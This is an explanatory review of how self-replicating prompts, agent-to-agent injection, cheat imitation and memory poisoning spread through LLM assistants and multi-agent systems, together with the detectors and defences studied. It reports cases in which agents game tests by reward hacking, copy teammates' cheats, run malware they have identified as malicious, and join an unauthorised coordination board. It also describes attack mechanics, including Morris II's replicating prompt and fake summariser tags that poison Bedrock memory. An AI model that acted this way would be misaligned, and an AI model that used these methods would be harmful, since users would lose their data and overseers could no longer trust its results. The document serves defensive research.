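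The best-known example is Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built for *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). It spreads between email assistants and is named after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. Morris II is only text in an email, unlike the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which uses a language model to plan break-ins to other machines.

### Storage, retrieval, generation and sending

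Morris II depends on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's context before the model writes. An email assistant with RAG converts each stored email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the email's content. When the user asks for a draft, the assistant also embeds the request and retrieves the emails with the most similar embeddings.

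Suppose an attacker sends a hostile email to Anna, whose assistant stores all her mail. A few days later, Ben emails her about a related subject, and she asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background, and the model copies the hostile text into the draft. Anna sends the reply and Ben's assistant stores it, so the hostile text has reached Ben's assistant even though the attacker needed only Anna's address.

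| Role | What Anna's assistant does | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Saves the attacker's email | A rule against storing mail from strangers |
| Retrieval | Selects it as background for the reply to Ben | Other emails match the request better |
| Generation | Writes a draft containing the hostile text | The model ignores or garbles the text |
| Sending | Delivers the draft to Ben, whose assistant stores it | Anna notices the text and deletes it |

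Cohen and colleagues suggest storing only mail from known senders, though this would give the model less background. That rule could stop the attacker's first email, but it would do little against later copies, because the next one reaches Ben from Anna, whom he knows.

The hostile text has three parts: $j$, which persuades the model to accept instructions from an email, $r$, which tells it to reproduce the whole text, and $m$, which describes a harmful task. For a model $G$, the prompt replicates if

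$$G(a_1 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, b_1) \rightarrow a_2 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p_2 \,\|\, b_2$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are harmless text around the prompt, and $p_2$ is the result of the task, such as a list of private details from Anna's other emails. The output again contains $j$, $r$ and $m$, so it can serve as the next input.

The model does not determine who receives the draft, so Anna's private details go to Ben, and the attacker does not normally see them. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing users or sending spam.

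### Three thousand drafts from Enron's mailboxes

The first version of the study targeted Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, according to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*. A 2025 revision has more detailed measurements. Cohen and colleagues took 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, 50 that each had sent and 50 that each had received, and added the worm to every mailbox. They then had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, write 1,000 emails from a subject line, 1,000 expanded versions of an existing email and 1,000 replies.

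Cohen and colleagues calculated a combined success rate by multiplying the rates at which the assistant retrieved the worm, copied it exactly and disclosed private data. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails per draft, the combined rate was about 20% for replies and expanded emails. It was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the worm began with a paragraph about Enron and the subject lines did not mention the company. They conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails.

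That rate depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. For each draft, the assistant chose 20 emails from only 100. A random choice would have included the worm 20% of the time, so the result is about what random selection would produce if the model copied the worm every time it was included. A real mailbox may hold many thousands of emails, so the attacker's email would have to match the subject of later messages closely enough to be chosen much more often than by chance.

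A poorly matched email can be retrieved less often than one chosen at random. In a separate test, the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox. It retrieved the worm 77% of the time when the worm's email opened with the Enron paragraph, but less than 20% of the time when it opened with a generic greeting.

Another experiment measured how well the worm survives repeated copying. The researchers put the 20 employees in random order and passed the worm from one to the next, using each generated email as input for the following one. They repeated this with 50 different orders. The worm was always among the emails given to the model, so the experiment did not test retrieval.

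With ten emails in the context, the success rate stayed near 100% over 20 hops on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% by the last hop on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models date from 2024. An attempt counted as a success only if the output included both an exact copy of the prompt and private data. The researchers call their measure of copying a lower bound because a slightly altered copy may still work.

### The arithmetic of spread

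If 64% of the chains survive 20 hops, and each hop succeeds independently with the same probability $s$, then

$$s^{20} = 0.64 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 0.64^{1/20} \approx 0.978$$

Gemini 1.5 Pro would therefore pass on the worm about 97.8% of the time after retrieving it. The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, do not fit a constant rate. Its success rate stayed above 90% until hop 11, then fell to between 40% and 80% by hop 20, depending on how many emails the model received. A constant rate that led to 40% at hop 20 would already have lowered the success rate to 60% by hop 11. Cohen and colleagues attribute the late decline to randomness in the model's output. Small changes may also have accumulated from copy to copy.

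Retrieval matters much more than copying for any particular chain. At a combined success rate of 20% per message, a given chain of three messages would succeed only 0.8% of the time. A worm can still spread because each infected assistant sends many messages. If it sends $n$ messages, each to a different uninfected assistant, and each succeeds with probability $q$, the average number of new infections is

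$$R = nq$$

With $q = 0.2$, $R$ exceeds 1 when $n$ is greater than 5. An infected assistant that writes to ten new assistants infects two on average, and if each of those also writes to ten, the tenth generation contains about a thousand infections.

This calculation assumes that every recipient uses an assistant that stores incoming mail and retrieves it for later drafts. If only one recipient in ten does, an infected assistant has to write to more than 50 new people. People also write mostly to the same colleagues, so a worm inside one company would soon run out of uninfected mailboxes. The calculation also ignores users who delete the strange text from a draft. Users seem likely to do this, because Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt and the private data are visible. An attacker may be able to hide the prompt in invisible characters, but the private data would still be visible.

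The number of new infections also varies by chance around the average. If each message independently has a 20% chance of succeeding, an assistant that writes to six new assistants infects 1.2 on average, but it infects none 26% of the time ($0.8^6$). In practice the successes would not be independent, because an assistant that rarely retrieves the worm for one draft may rarely retrieve it for others on similar subjects.

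*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version of the study published at a security conference, makes a much larger estimate. Its abstract reports that each compromised client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. At a 20% success rate, this would require about 100 messages to different uninfected assistants in that time. Few people write to that many new correspondents in three days, so the estimate probably does not describe an ordinary mailbox at that success rate.

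A single value of $R$ can also mislead when a network contains different kinds of agent. Suppose each agent infects an average of 0.5 agents of its own kind and 0.6 of the other. Neither kind could sustain the spread alone, but in a mixed network, each agent causes an average of 1.1 new infections. Matsuoka (2026) calculates a growth factor of 1.092 for a similar case with two classes of agent in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Isolating the agents from outside contact and limiting what they store lowers it to 0.381. The inputs are hypothetical, so the example explains how such controls could stop a worm but does not predict how fast a real one would spread.

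### A detector of copied text

Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which uses the worm's need to copy itself. It compares each draft with every email the model received, using three standard measures of textual overlap:

- BLEU counts short sequences of words that appear in both texts.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order.
- METEOR matches individual words and allows some variation.

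A simple classifier takes the highest score on each measure and estimates whether the draft contains a worm. It needs no further call to a language model, so it adds little delay or cost.

On Enron emails, the detector caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts. It also did well with different harmful tasks and new wording for $j$. It was less reliable on Hillary Clinton's published emails, where its detection scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 depending on the measures used (0.5 is chance). Cohen and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

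Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, examined DonkeyRail, a later public version of the detector. The public code miscalculated all 21 available pairs of error rates because it interpolated between thresholds instead of counting the detector's actual decisions. Correcting this lowers the false alarm rate from 2.2% to 1.9% for the version with all three measures, and from 50% to 1.5% for one simpler version.

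A more serious problem is that the detector checks for copied words, but a model can reword an instruction without changing its effect, as the summariser in the meeting pipeline might. METEOR allows for some rewording, but an alarm threshold low enough to catch looser paraphrases would also flag more harmless drafts that quote an earlier email.

Xiao tested this with a harmless instruction in a chain of three email agents. Each agent received an email with a new ticket number and a stored message that asked it to do a small sum with that number and pass the procedure on. The test used 72 versions of the message, including paraphrases and encoded text. Xiao counted the first agent's output as working if both later agents did the sum correctly. Because each had a different number, neither could succeed by copying an earlier answer.

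On GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 19 of the 72 outputs worked. Xiao then ran the detector on them and on 192 legitimate replies, including many for which the user had explicitly asked for copied text.

| Output from GPT-6 Luna | Flagged at the standard threshold |
|---|---|
| Working attack | 11 of 19 |
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 |
| Requested paraphrase | 2 of 48 |
| Requested quotation | 37 of 48 |
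| Requested reuse of a template | 31 of 48 |

The detector missed eight working attacks and flagged 70 legitimate replies. Raising the threshold cut false alarms to 15, but the detector then caught only one attack. Half of the legitimate tasks required copying, so the false alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary email. The 19 attacks are also too few to establish how often the detector would miss other worms, and all are variations on one procedure.

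Better measures of similarity would not fully solve the problem. Xiao points out that two identical drafts may need different decisions if the company allows one recipient to see the copied text but not the other. A detector that checks only the text cannot distinguish these cases.

### Infection from agent to agent

In a team of agents, one agent's message goes directly into the next agent's prompt, so hostile text can spread without an assistant having to retrieve it from a mailbox. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested self-replicating prompts in such teams. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the attack, and the others refined its answer as strategist, summariser, editor and writer.

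The infected text can give each agent a different task. In one data theft scenario, the document reader passes the prompt to an agent with database access, which adds private records and passes everything to a coding agent. The coding agent then writes code to send the records to the attacker. No single agent has all the access the theft requires. In other scenarios, the last agent shows the user a malicious link but leaves out the copied prompt, so the user sees no sign of the infection.

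Lee and Tiwari compared a self-replicating prompt attack with a simpler one that did not replicate and only made the first agent pass an instruction to the second. When every agent could see the full message history, self-replication made scams, malware links and manipulated content 14% more successful on GPT-4o and 209% more on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But for data theft with more than three agents, the simpler attack did about 8% better, probably because copying the prompt added work to an already complicated task.

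When agents saw only part of the history, a prompt had to copy itself to get past the second agent. The success rate of self-replicating prompts was still about 20% lower than with a shared history, because the chain ended if any agent failed to copy the prompt.

The attack worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4o was also better at recognising it. GPT-4o ignored the hostile text in 66% of the failed attacks against it, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which more often garbled the prompt or did nothing. A model that follows instructions better can therefore help a worm spread, unless it is also better at telling legitimate instructions from an attacker's.

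Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached all 10 agents in an average of 4.7 turns and all 50 in about 10.7. It spread quickly at first and then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

This result depended on manipulating the agents' memory retrieval. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the plain infection prompt an average score of 1.94, and the infection died out after about three turns. When the prompt also included a request for a high rating, the score rose to 10 and the infection spread. As with Morris II, the text had to be retrieved before it could be copied.

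### Tagging agent messages

Lee and Tiwari's defense, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name before each message to show the next agent that the message did not come from the user. Used alone, it lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style influences models more than its label does. The agent's name, like a role tag, also doesn't show who originally wrote the text.

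Tagging worked much better when combined with other measures. The attack success rate fell to 3% when the researchers also told agents never to change the user's instructions, and to zero when they added special symbols to separate agents' messages from the user's.

These low rates may rise if attackers adapt. The symbols alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari changed the format of the infection prompt. They wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

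Changes to a system's architecture may help more. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways to inject prompts into a system of six agents. Four architectural defences together reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

### Results on newer models

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) found that Morris II's prompt still worked on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024 that is newer than the models the prompt was written for. Results from 2026 vary much more between models.

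In Xiao's test, GPT-6.1 Sol passed on a working instruction in none of the 72 chains, while GPT-6 Luna did so in 19. Sol used some reasoning before it answered and Luna used none, so the difference may come partly from the settings. Because the instruction was harmless, a refusal to do damage could not have protected either model.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents spread by persuasion. They gave one of six coding agents a system prompt that promoted an idea and told the agent to convert the others. They had improved these prompts over several generations by keeping and altering the ones that spread best. An ideology of AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, for example,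 abandoned their coding to work on whale conservation.

The ideas spread poorly when the infected agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent. A short warning about self-propagating ideas in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". An outside attacker would also have to infect the first agent without access to its system prompt. However, the agents discussed the ideas in their own words, so a detector that looks for copied text would have found little to match.

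An agent may also adopt a harmful plan that it would not have devised itself. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents unfinished work in which an earlier agent had begun to do something prohibited, and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, agents did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and 40% to 95% of inherited ones. Inherited work led to harm more often than direct requests for the same action, by 5 to 45 percentage points. Wu and colleagues wrote the unsafe work with a modified model and tested only one handover, so they did not show that the unsafe work would keep spreading.

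OpenAI found self-replicating prompts with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the attacks made research versions of GPT-5.4-mini copy hostile text into emails and files, and made GPT-5.5 repost it in Slack. In one example, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports before it copied the attack into another file. None of the examples shows a second agent reading a copy and making another.

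OpenAI now includes self-replication among the attacks GPT-Red trains on, so that future models can be trained to resist it. OpenAI credits earlier training with GPT-Red for a sixfold reduction in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. That figure is weak evidence about worms, because they arrive in messages from others, while in a direct injection the attacker prompts the model directly.

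### Whether such a worm has spread outside laboratories

There appears to be no public record of a self-replicating prompt spreading through real users' assistants. Cohen and colleagues tested the Morris II worm only on an application they had built, to avoid releasing it. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tools, according to Cross. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one seen on public email systems. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) includes AgentHopper, which spreads between coding assistants through shared code repositories, but it was also a demonstration.

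However, agents have influenced one another at scale without a self-replicating prompt. According to an investigation summarised by Wu and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during an evaluation, and about 700 took part in the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents exchanged information and coordinated their work on the board, but it remains unclear how they first found it. Wu and colleagues consider it possible that the agents had a hidden connection, found the board independently or received the same clue in their tasks.

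## Agents that obey other agents

An attacker who targets a team of agents often doesn't need a self-replicating prompt, which has to be copied almost intact at every step. The attacker only has to mislead one agent, which then asks a second agent to act. The second may treat the request as ordinary work from another agent on its team. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) expects exchanges between agents to become more common soon and suggests they could eventually outnumber those that involve people.

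### One command by three routes

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source of a request affects how likely a model is to run malware. They gave each of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a tool that runs commands on a Linux computer. The malicious command unpacks and starts a program that lets an outsider control the machine. The system prompt contained an instruction to work "efficiently and securely" but no further security advice.

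In the first route, a user sent the command together with a manipulative message. In the second, the researchers hid the same text in a document, which the agent retrieved when a user asked a harmless question. In the third, one agent retrieved the poisoned document and passed the command, without the manipulative message, to a second agent that had the command tool.

The researchers tried six prompts per model and route, each combining one of two messages with one of three versions of the command. They counted a model as vulnerable if at least one prompt worked. The last column of the table uses their detailed results to count every prompt separately.

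| Route | Vulnerable models, earlier version | Vulnerable models, latest version | Successful prompts, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

The earlier version of the paper described a steady rise from users to documents to peers, but documents come last in the latest version. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted on all three routes in the earlier version and failed on all three in the latest, so the result for a single model depends heavily on how many prompts the researchers try.

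Across all prompts, the models ran the malware only slightly more often for a peer agent than for a user, and three models account for the whole gap. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, which were the best at refusing users, together ran it for 3 of 18 prompts from a user and 13 of 18 from a peer. The other 15 models ran it for 77 of 90 prompts from a user and 75 of 90 from a peer, so most of them would run it for almost anyone.

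Even for those three, the wording and the system prompt changed along with the sender. The user sent two crude messages, one that replaced letters with digits and demanded immediate action, and one that told the model to ignore what it knew. The peer sent a bare command. Wording like the user's can push a model into obeying, but it can also reveal the attack. One of the user's messages succeeded 61% of the time and the other 87%, so changing the wording mattered more than changing the sender. Only the second agent's system prompt stated that other agents would invoke it to complete operations. A cleaner test would send the same bare command under the same system prompt, once from a user and once from an agent.

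### Why a model may refuse a user and obey a peer

Lupinacci and colleagues blame safety training, which they believe focuses on conversations with people and neglects those between AI systems. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it, and simpler causes may also contribute.

One explanation is that the two agents divide the decision. The first agent only forwards a command, which seems less serious than running it. The second runs the command but receives neither the document nor the user's question. A model might well detect that a question about a document does not call for installing software, but only if the question is in its input.

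The second agent may also obey because of where the first agent's message appears in the conversation. The usual role tags don't include one for another agent, so a developer is likely to put the message where a user's message would go. Since the system prompt describes the second agent's job as carrying out user requests, the agent would obey even if it ranked its instructions exactly as its developer intended.

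Models also do not always refuse an attack they recognise. In 11 of the 80 successful prompts on the user route, the model identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested six frontier models with a malicious advisor in three simulated work settings. The models followed bad advice even though they could accurately estimate the advisor's intentions when asked. Improving detection of bad intentions would therefore not be enough if a model does not use that judgement when it chooses an action.

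Developers add to the problem when they build trust into the software that connects agents. According to *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), such software often assumes a basic level of trust between agents, with no limits on what one may ask of another and no way to withdraw the trust later.

### An approval that nobody checks again

A misled agent can do harm without passing on a dangerous command. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes an example in a six-agent workflow. In the test version, a retrieval agent reads company filings, a code agent does calculations, and a compliance agent checks the results against financial regulations. An analysis agent and an output agent do the rest of the work, and an orchestrator hands out tasks and collects the answers.

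Suppose the compliance agent calls a tool and the response contains a hidden order to approve every request. The agent follows the order and sends the orchestrator an approval. The orchestrator trusts the compliance agent, so it passes the approval on without checking it.

By then the attacker's text is gone. The orchestrator has received an approval in the expected form from the agent responsible for approvals, just as it would if nothing were wrong. A detector of copied text, like the one for Morris II, would find no match. The orchestrator also cannot distinguish an approval based on the regulations from one based on the hidden order unless it goes back to the original figures and repeats the work it delegated.

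Approvals influence models largely through their format, and format can mislead a model even when no one has given an order. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) argues that one stage of a pipeline may infer intent from the format of another stage's output and pass it on as if someone had authorised it. His online summary, *Research*, mentions that models treated settings inside a block of data as directives and turned them into code. His tests used only text, with no tools or code execution, so they show what models wrote but not what a working pipeline would have done.

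The six-agent tests measured actions outside an agent's permitted scope. The researchers sent 50 versions of each of 14 attacks to systems built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate among the three. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time through user input, 43% through tool output, 31% through messages between agents, and 28% through the orchestrator's coordination. Messages from agents were therefore less dangerous than tool output, whereas Lupinacci and colleagues found peer agents more dangerous than documents. The two studies' tasks and counting methods differ too much to settle which route is generally weaker. All three models date from 2024, and the highest of three rates overstates what a typical system would suffer.

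### A cheat that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also lead one another to misbehave without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. Software applied the label "accepted" to any code that passed the visible tests, including code written to fit the faulty one. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, which usually included these labels.

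OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran about 16,000 of the agents, cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two figures come from teams of live agents, which were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too, which would widen the gap. Vaid therefore also controlled what the record contained. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% on GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% on GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% on GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

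Luna's starting rate of 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid added this sentence to the instructions of single agents, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Twelve larger networks had 256 agents each, and every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents honestly submitted correct code that failed the faulty test. Across the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds.

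The planted cheater did not cause all of this cheating. Each network had 191 live agents, so 11% is about 21 agents, and at most six had seen the cheat by then. The others must have started on their own. Vaid found a probable reason in a separate experiment, where seeing six honest teammates fail raised the cheating rate from 0% to 14%. Neighbours then copied the agents that had started cheating. On a second problem, none of the agents in these networks cheated, so cheating also depends strongly on the task.

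Similar behaviour has appeared outside planned experiments on cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical theorems. One found that it could make an unproven statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, and other agents found the fraudulent proofs when they looked there for good technique.

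The OpenAI agents that shared a message board before the Hugging Face intrusion also used exploits that others had posted. But the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on the board may therefore have been inclined to cheat anyway, so the incident is weaker evidence of contagion than Vaid's experiments.

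Agents can also cause trouble by being helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied pairs of coding agents that did each other favours, some of which broke the work of absent teams. On GPT-6 Luna, about four in five favours followed a request from the other agent, and the agent doing the favour volunteered the rest. The requesting agent always also had a safe way to finish its task.

### Imitation and injection

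Vaid's agents copied an example rather than obeying an injected instruction. The record contained code, usually with a label, but no instruction to copy it. A filter that searches messages for instructions would have passed every entry.

A further experiment supports this distinction. When the cheating agent also recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. If the agents had been following another agent's instructions, the recommendation should have led more of them to cheat.

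An example may be persuasive because its label acts as permission, or because its code supplies a method that works where every honest attempt fails. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, although the code stayed the same, so permission matters. But 68% is still high for a method now recorded as punished, which suggests that having a working method matters too.

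The result was similar with an AI reviewer. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but rejected cheats stayed visible in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat there cheated too.

The source of the example also had some influence. All 84 agents copied a cheat when it was labeled as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was labeled as their own earlier attempt. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenter (48 of 84 cases compared with 11 of 84). This fits the idea that models readily accept text in a model's style, but the two sets of cheats contained different code, so the quality of the code may explain the difference.

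Agents appeared to show better judgement in *The Troy Moment* (2026), which also used an impossible task with a conflicting test. They typically verified what live peers told them before acting on it, and models differed in how they treated the same evidence. Verification would not necessarily have helped Vaid's agents, because testing a teammate's cheat would only confirm that it passes. An agent also needs to check whether the rules allow it.

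An attacker could exploit imitation without writing any instructions, by getting one bad example into a shared record with an "accepted" label. Vaid planted such examples to test their effect on coding tasks. An attacker would still need a way to write to the record or to fool the check that assigns the labels.

### What a signature proves

The simplest way to exploit trust between agents is to impersonate one of them, and cryptographic signatures prevent that. In the six-agent system, each message carried a signature and a record of its author, task and earlier contributors. Receiving agents set unsigned messages aside.

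The researchers tested signing alongside three other defences. Sanitisation checks the format and length of messages at each agent's boundary and uses a classifier to look for instructions. Tool restriction gives each agent only the tools its role requires. Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in who sends what to whom. The table gives the success rate of each kind of attack.

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Between agents | Orchestrator |
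|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing almost eliminated attacks between agents but had no effect on hostile tool output. In the approval example, the attack took place when the compliance agent read the tool's response. The agent then wrote the false approval itself, so the approval carries a valid signature, and the orchestrator can verify it correctly and still act on it. As with the signed meeting summary, the signature proves only where the message came from.

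The same reasoning raises a question about what the 2.8% measures. In one of the attacks between agents, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, which its software would presumably sign as usual. A drop this large makes most sense if the tests inserted hostile messages that lacked a valid signature. In that case, the figure measures protection against forgery and does not apply to compromised agents whose messages are validly signed.

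*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls an agent in this position "honest but vulnerable". The agent does not set out to violate the user's goals, but it may mistake planted text for an instruction it should follow. Checking its identity cannot reveal the problem, because it is the agent it claims to be. Signatures would not have helped in Vaid's teams either, because the cheats already appeared under the right teammates' names.

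### Checking the request against the user's authority

A company can instead check each request against what the original user asked for and is allowed to do. In the malware test, the user had only asked a question about a document. Software outside the models could have stored that question and the user's permissions, then refused to install a program regardless of which agent asked. The second agent could not make this check itself because it never received the question.

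Ordinary code can check whether a user has permission to install software, but it cannot judge whether an action serves the user's purpose, such as whether a database query helps answer their question. Developers tend to leave that judgement to another model. Because the second model reads the first model's output as input, text that misled the first may also mislead the second.

*What Guides the Agent?* locates the instruction that led to an action, and treats the user as trusted and outside content as untrusted. In a chain of agents, such a method would have to trace the action back to the person who started the work. If it stopped at the second agent's immediate caller, it would find an instruction from the first agent that appears legitimate.

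Although the reason for the decision was wrong, even a perfect authority check would pass the false approval, because the user wanted a compliance decision and the compliance agent was entitled to make it.

### Narrower tools

Limits on what an agent can do can stop an attack even if the agent trusts everything another agent tells it. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated their attack on three models with a tool meant only for testing whether another computer responds. The attack never worked when it came from another agent, because the receiving agent extracted only the network address it needed and ignored the rest of the command. It did work when it came from a user or a document, because the agent passed the whole text to the tool, which ran it. A tool that accepted only addresses would have prevented this too.

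The researchers then tried a file search tool that has an option for running commands. All three models ran the malware again, even on the peer route. A tool's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to its risk, and a developer has to remove or block every option that the agent does not need.

In the six-agent system, restricting tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. It left attacks between agents at 31%, presumably because an agent can do harm with the tools and messages its role permits. The compliance agent in the example can wrongly approve something with the permissions it already has.

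Permissions could also change as a system gathers evidence about an agent. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) treats trust as something to verify continuously and withdraw when necessary, and bases an agent's permissions on its current level of trust. This suits an agent that makes repeated errors, but it may react too late when an agent that has worked well for months reads a single hostile document.

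The four defences in the six-agent system work best together, and the researchers report that attacks then succeed 4.2% of the time overall. The success rates for the four kinds of attack average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks, so one of these figures is probably wrong, though both are low. The researchers refined their attacks against the system prompts but not against the new defences. They warn that adaptive attackers may do better and cite a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

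### Keeping bad examples out of the record

Signatures and permissions do little to prevent imitation, because the copying agent acts within its role and nobody has forged anything. The most direct remedy is to award the "accepted" label more carefully. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep a cheat from getting the label that makes it most persuasive.

Warnings from honest agents also help, particularly if they come early. After a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it had already been labelled as accepted. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, the number of cheaters fell from 61 of 80 without a warning to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Where the warning appeared also mattered, since a note in the shared record that an honest agent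 had stopped work had almost no effect.

A company could also delete rejected work from the record, so that later agents never see the method. Vaid proposes this for future research. But deletion would remove honest attempts that failed, which agents also learn from.

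## Summaries and files that an agent writes and later reads as instructions

The agents in Vaid's teams copied cheats from a record they shared. An agent that works alone also keeps records, such as summaries, notes and task lists, and reloads them in later sessions. Memory poisoning means getting hostile text into these records. The agent may act on the text long after the web page or email that carried it is gone.

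### A web page that became a system instruction

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated memory poisoning on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents. The team built a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read websites. They turned on Bedrock's memory feature, which keeps a separate memory for each user for up to 365 days. They used Amazon's Nova Premier model with Bedrock's default prompts and left Guardrails, an optional filter, off.

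When a session ends, Bedrock gives a language model the whole conversation to summarise, including everything the agent's tools returned. The attack relied on this summary.

| Step | What happens | Where the hostile text is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker persuades the user to give the assistant a link | On a web page, invisible to human readers |
| 2 | The assistant fetches the page and answers the user normally | In a tool result |
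| 3 | The session ends and a model summarises it | In the summariser's input, then in its summary |
| 4 | Bedrock stores the summary | In the user's memory |
| 5 | The user returns days later to book a trip | In the new session's system instructions |
| 6 | The assistant books the trip and sends the details to the attacker | In the assistant's plan |

The attack depends on step 3. Tags in the summariser's prompt mark where the conversation begins and ends. The page contained fake copies of these tags, so part of its text seemed to belong to the summariser's own instructions instead of the conversation. The model then included the attacker's instructions in the summary under an invented topic. Bedrock's default prompt may have made this easier, because it allows topics beyond the two it requires (the user's goals and the assistant's actions) and instructs the model never to forget a detail.

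The user saw nothing unusual in either session. The hidden text was aimed at the summariser and had nothing to do with the user's question, so the assistant left it out of its answer. In the later session, the assistant put the booking details into a web address and opened it with its web-reading tool. The same tool had brought in the hidden text, so a list of permitted websites, which Unit 42 recommends, could have blocked both the hostile page and the request that leaked the booking details.

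The summary would have moved the attacker's text from the bottom to the top of the ranking of roles that OpenAI trains its models to follow, although the attacker never had access to the system prompt.

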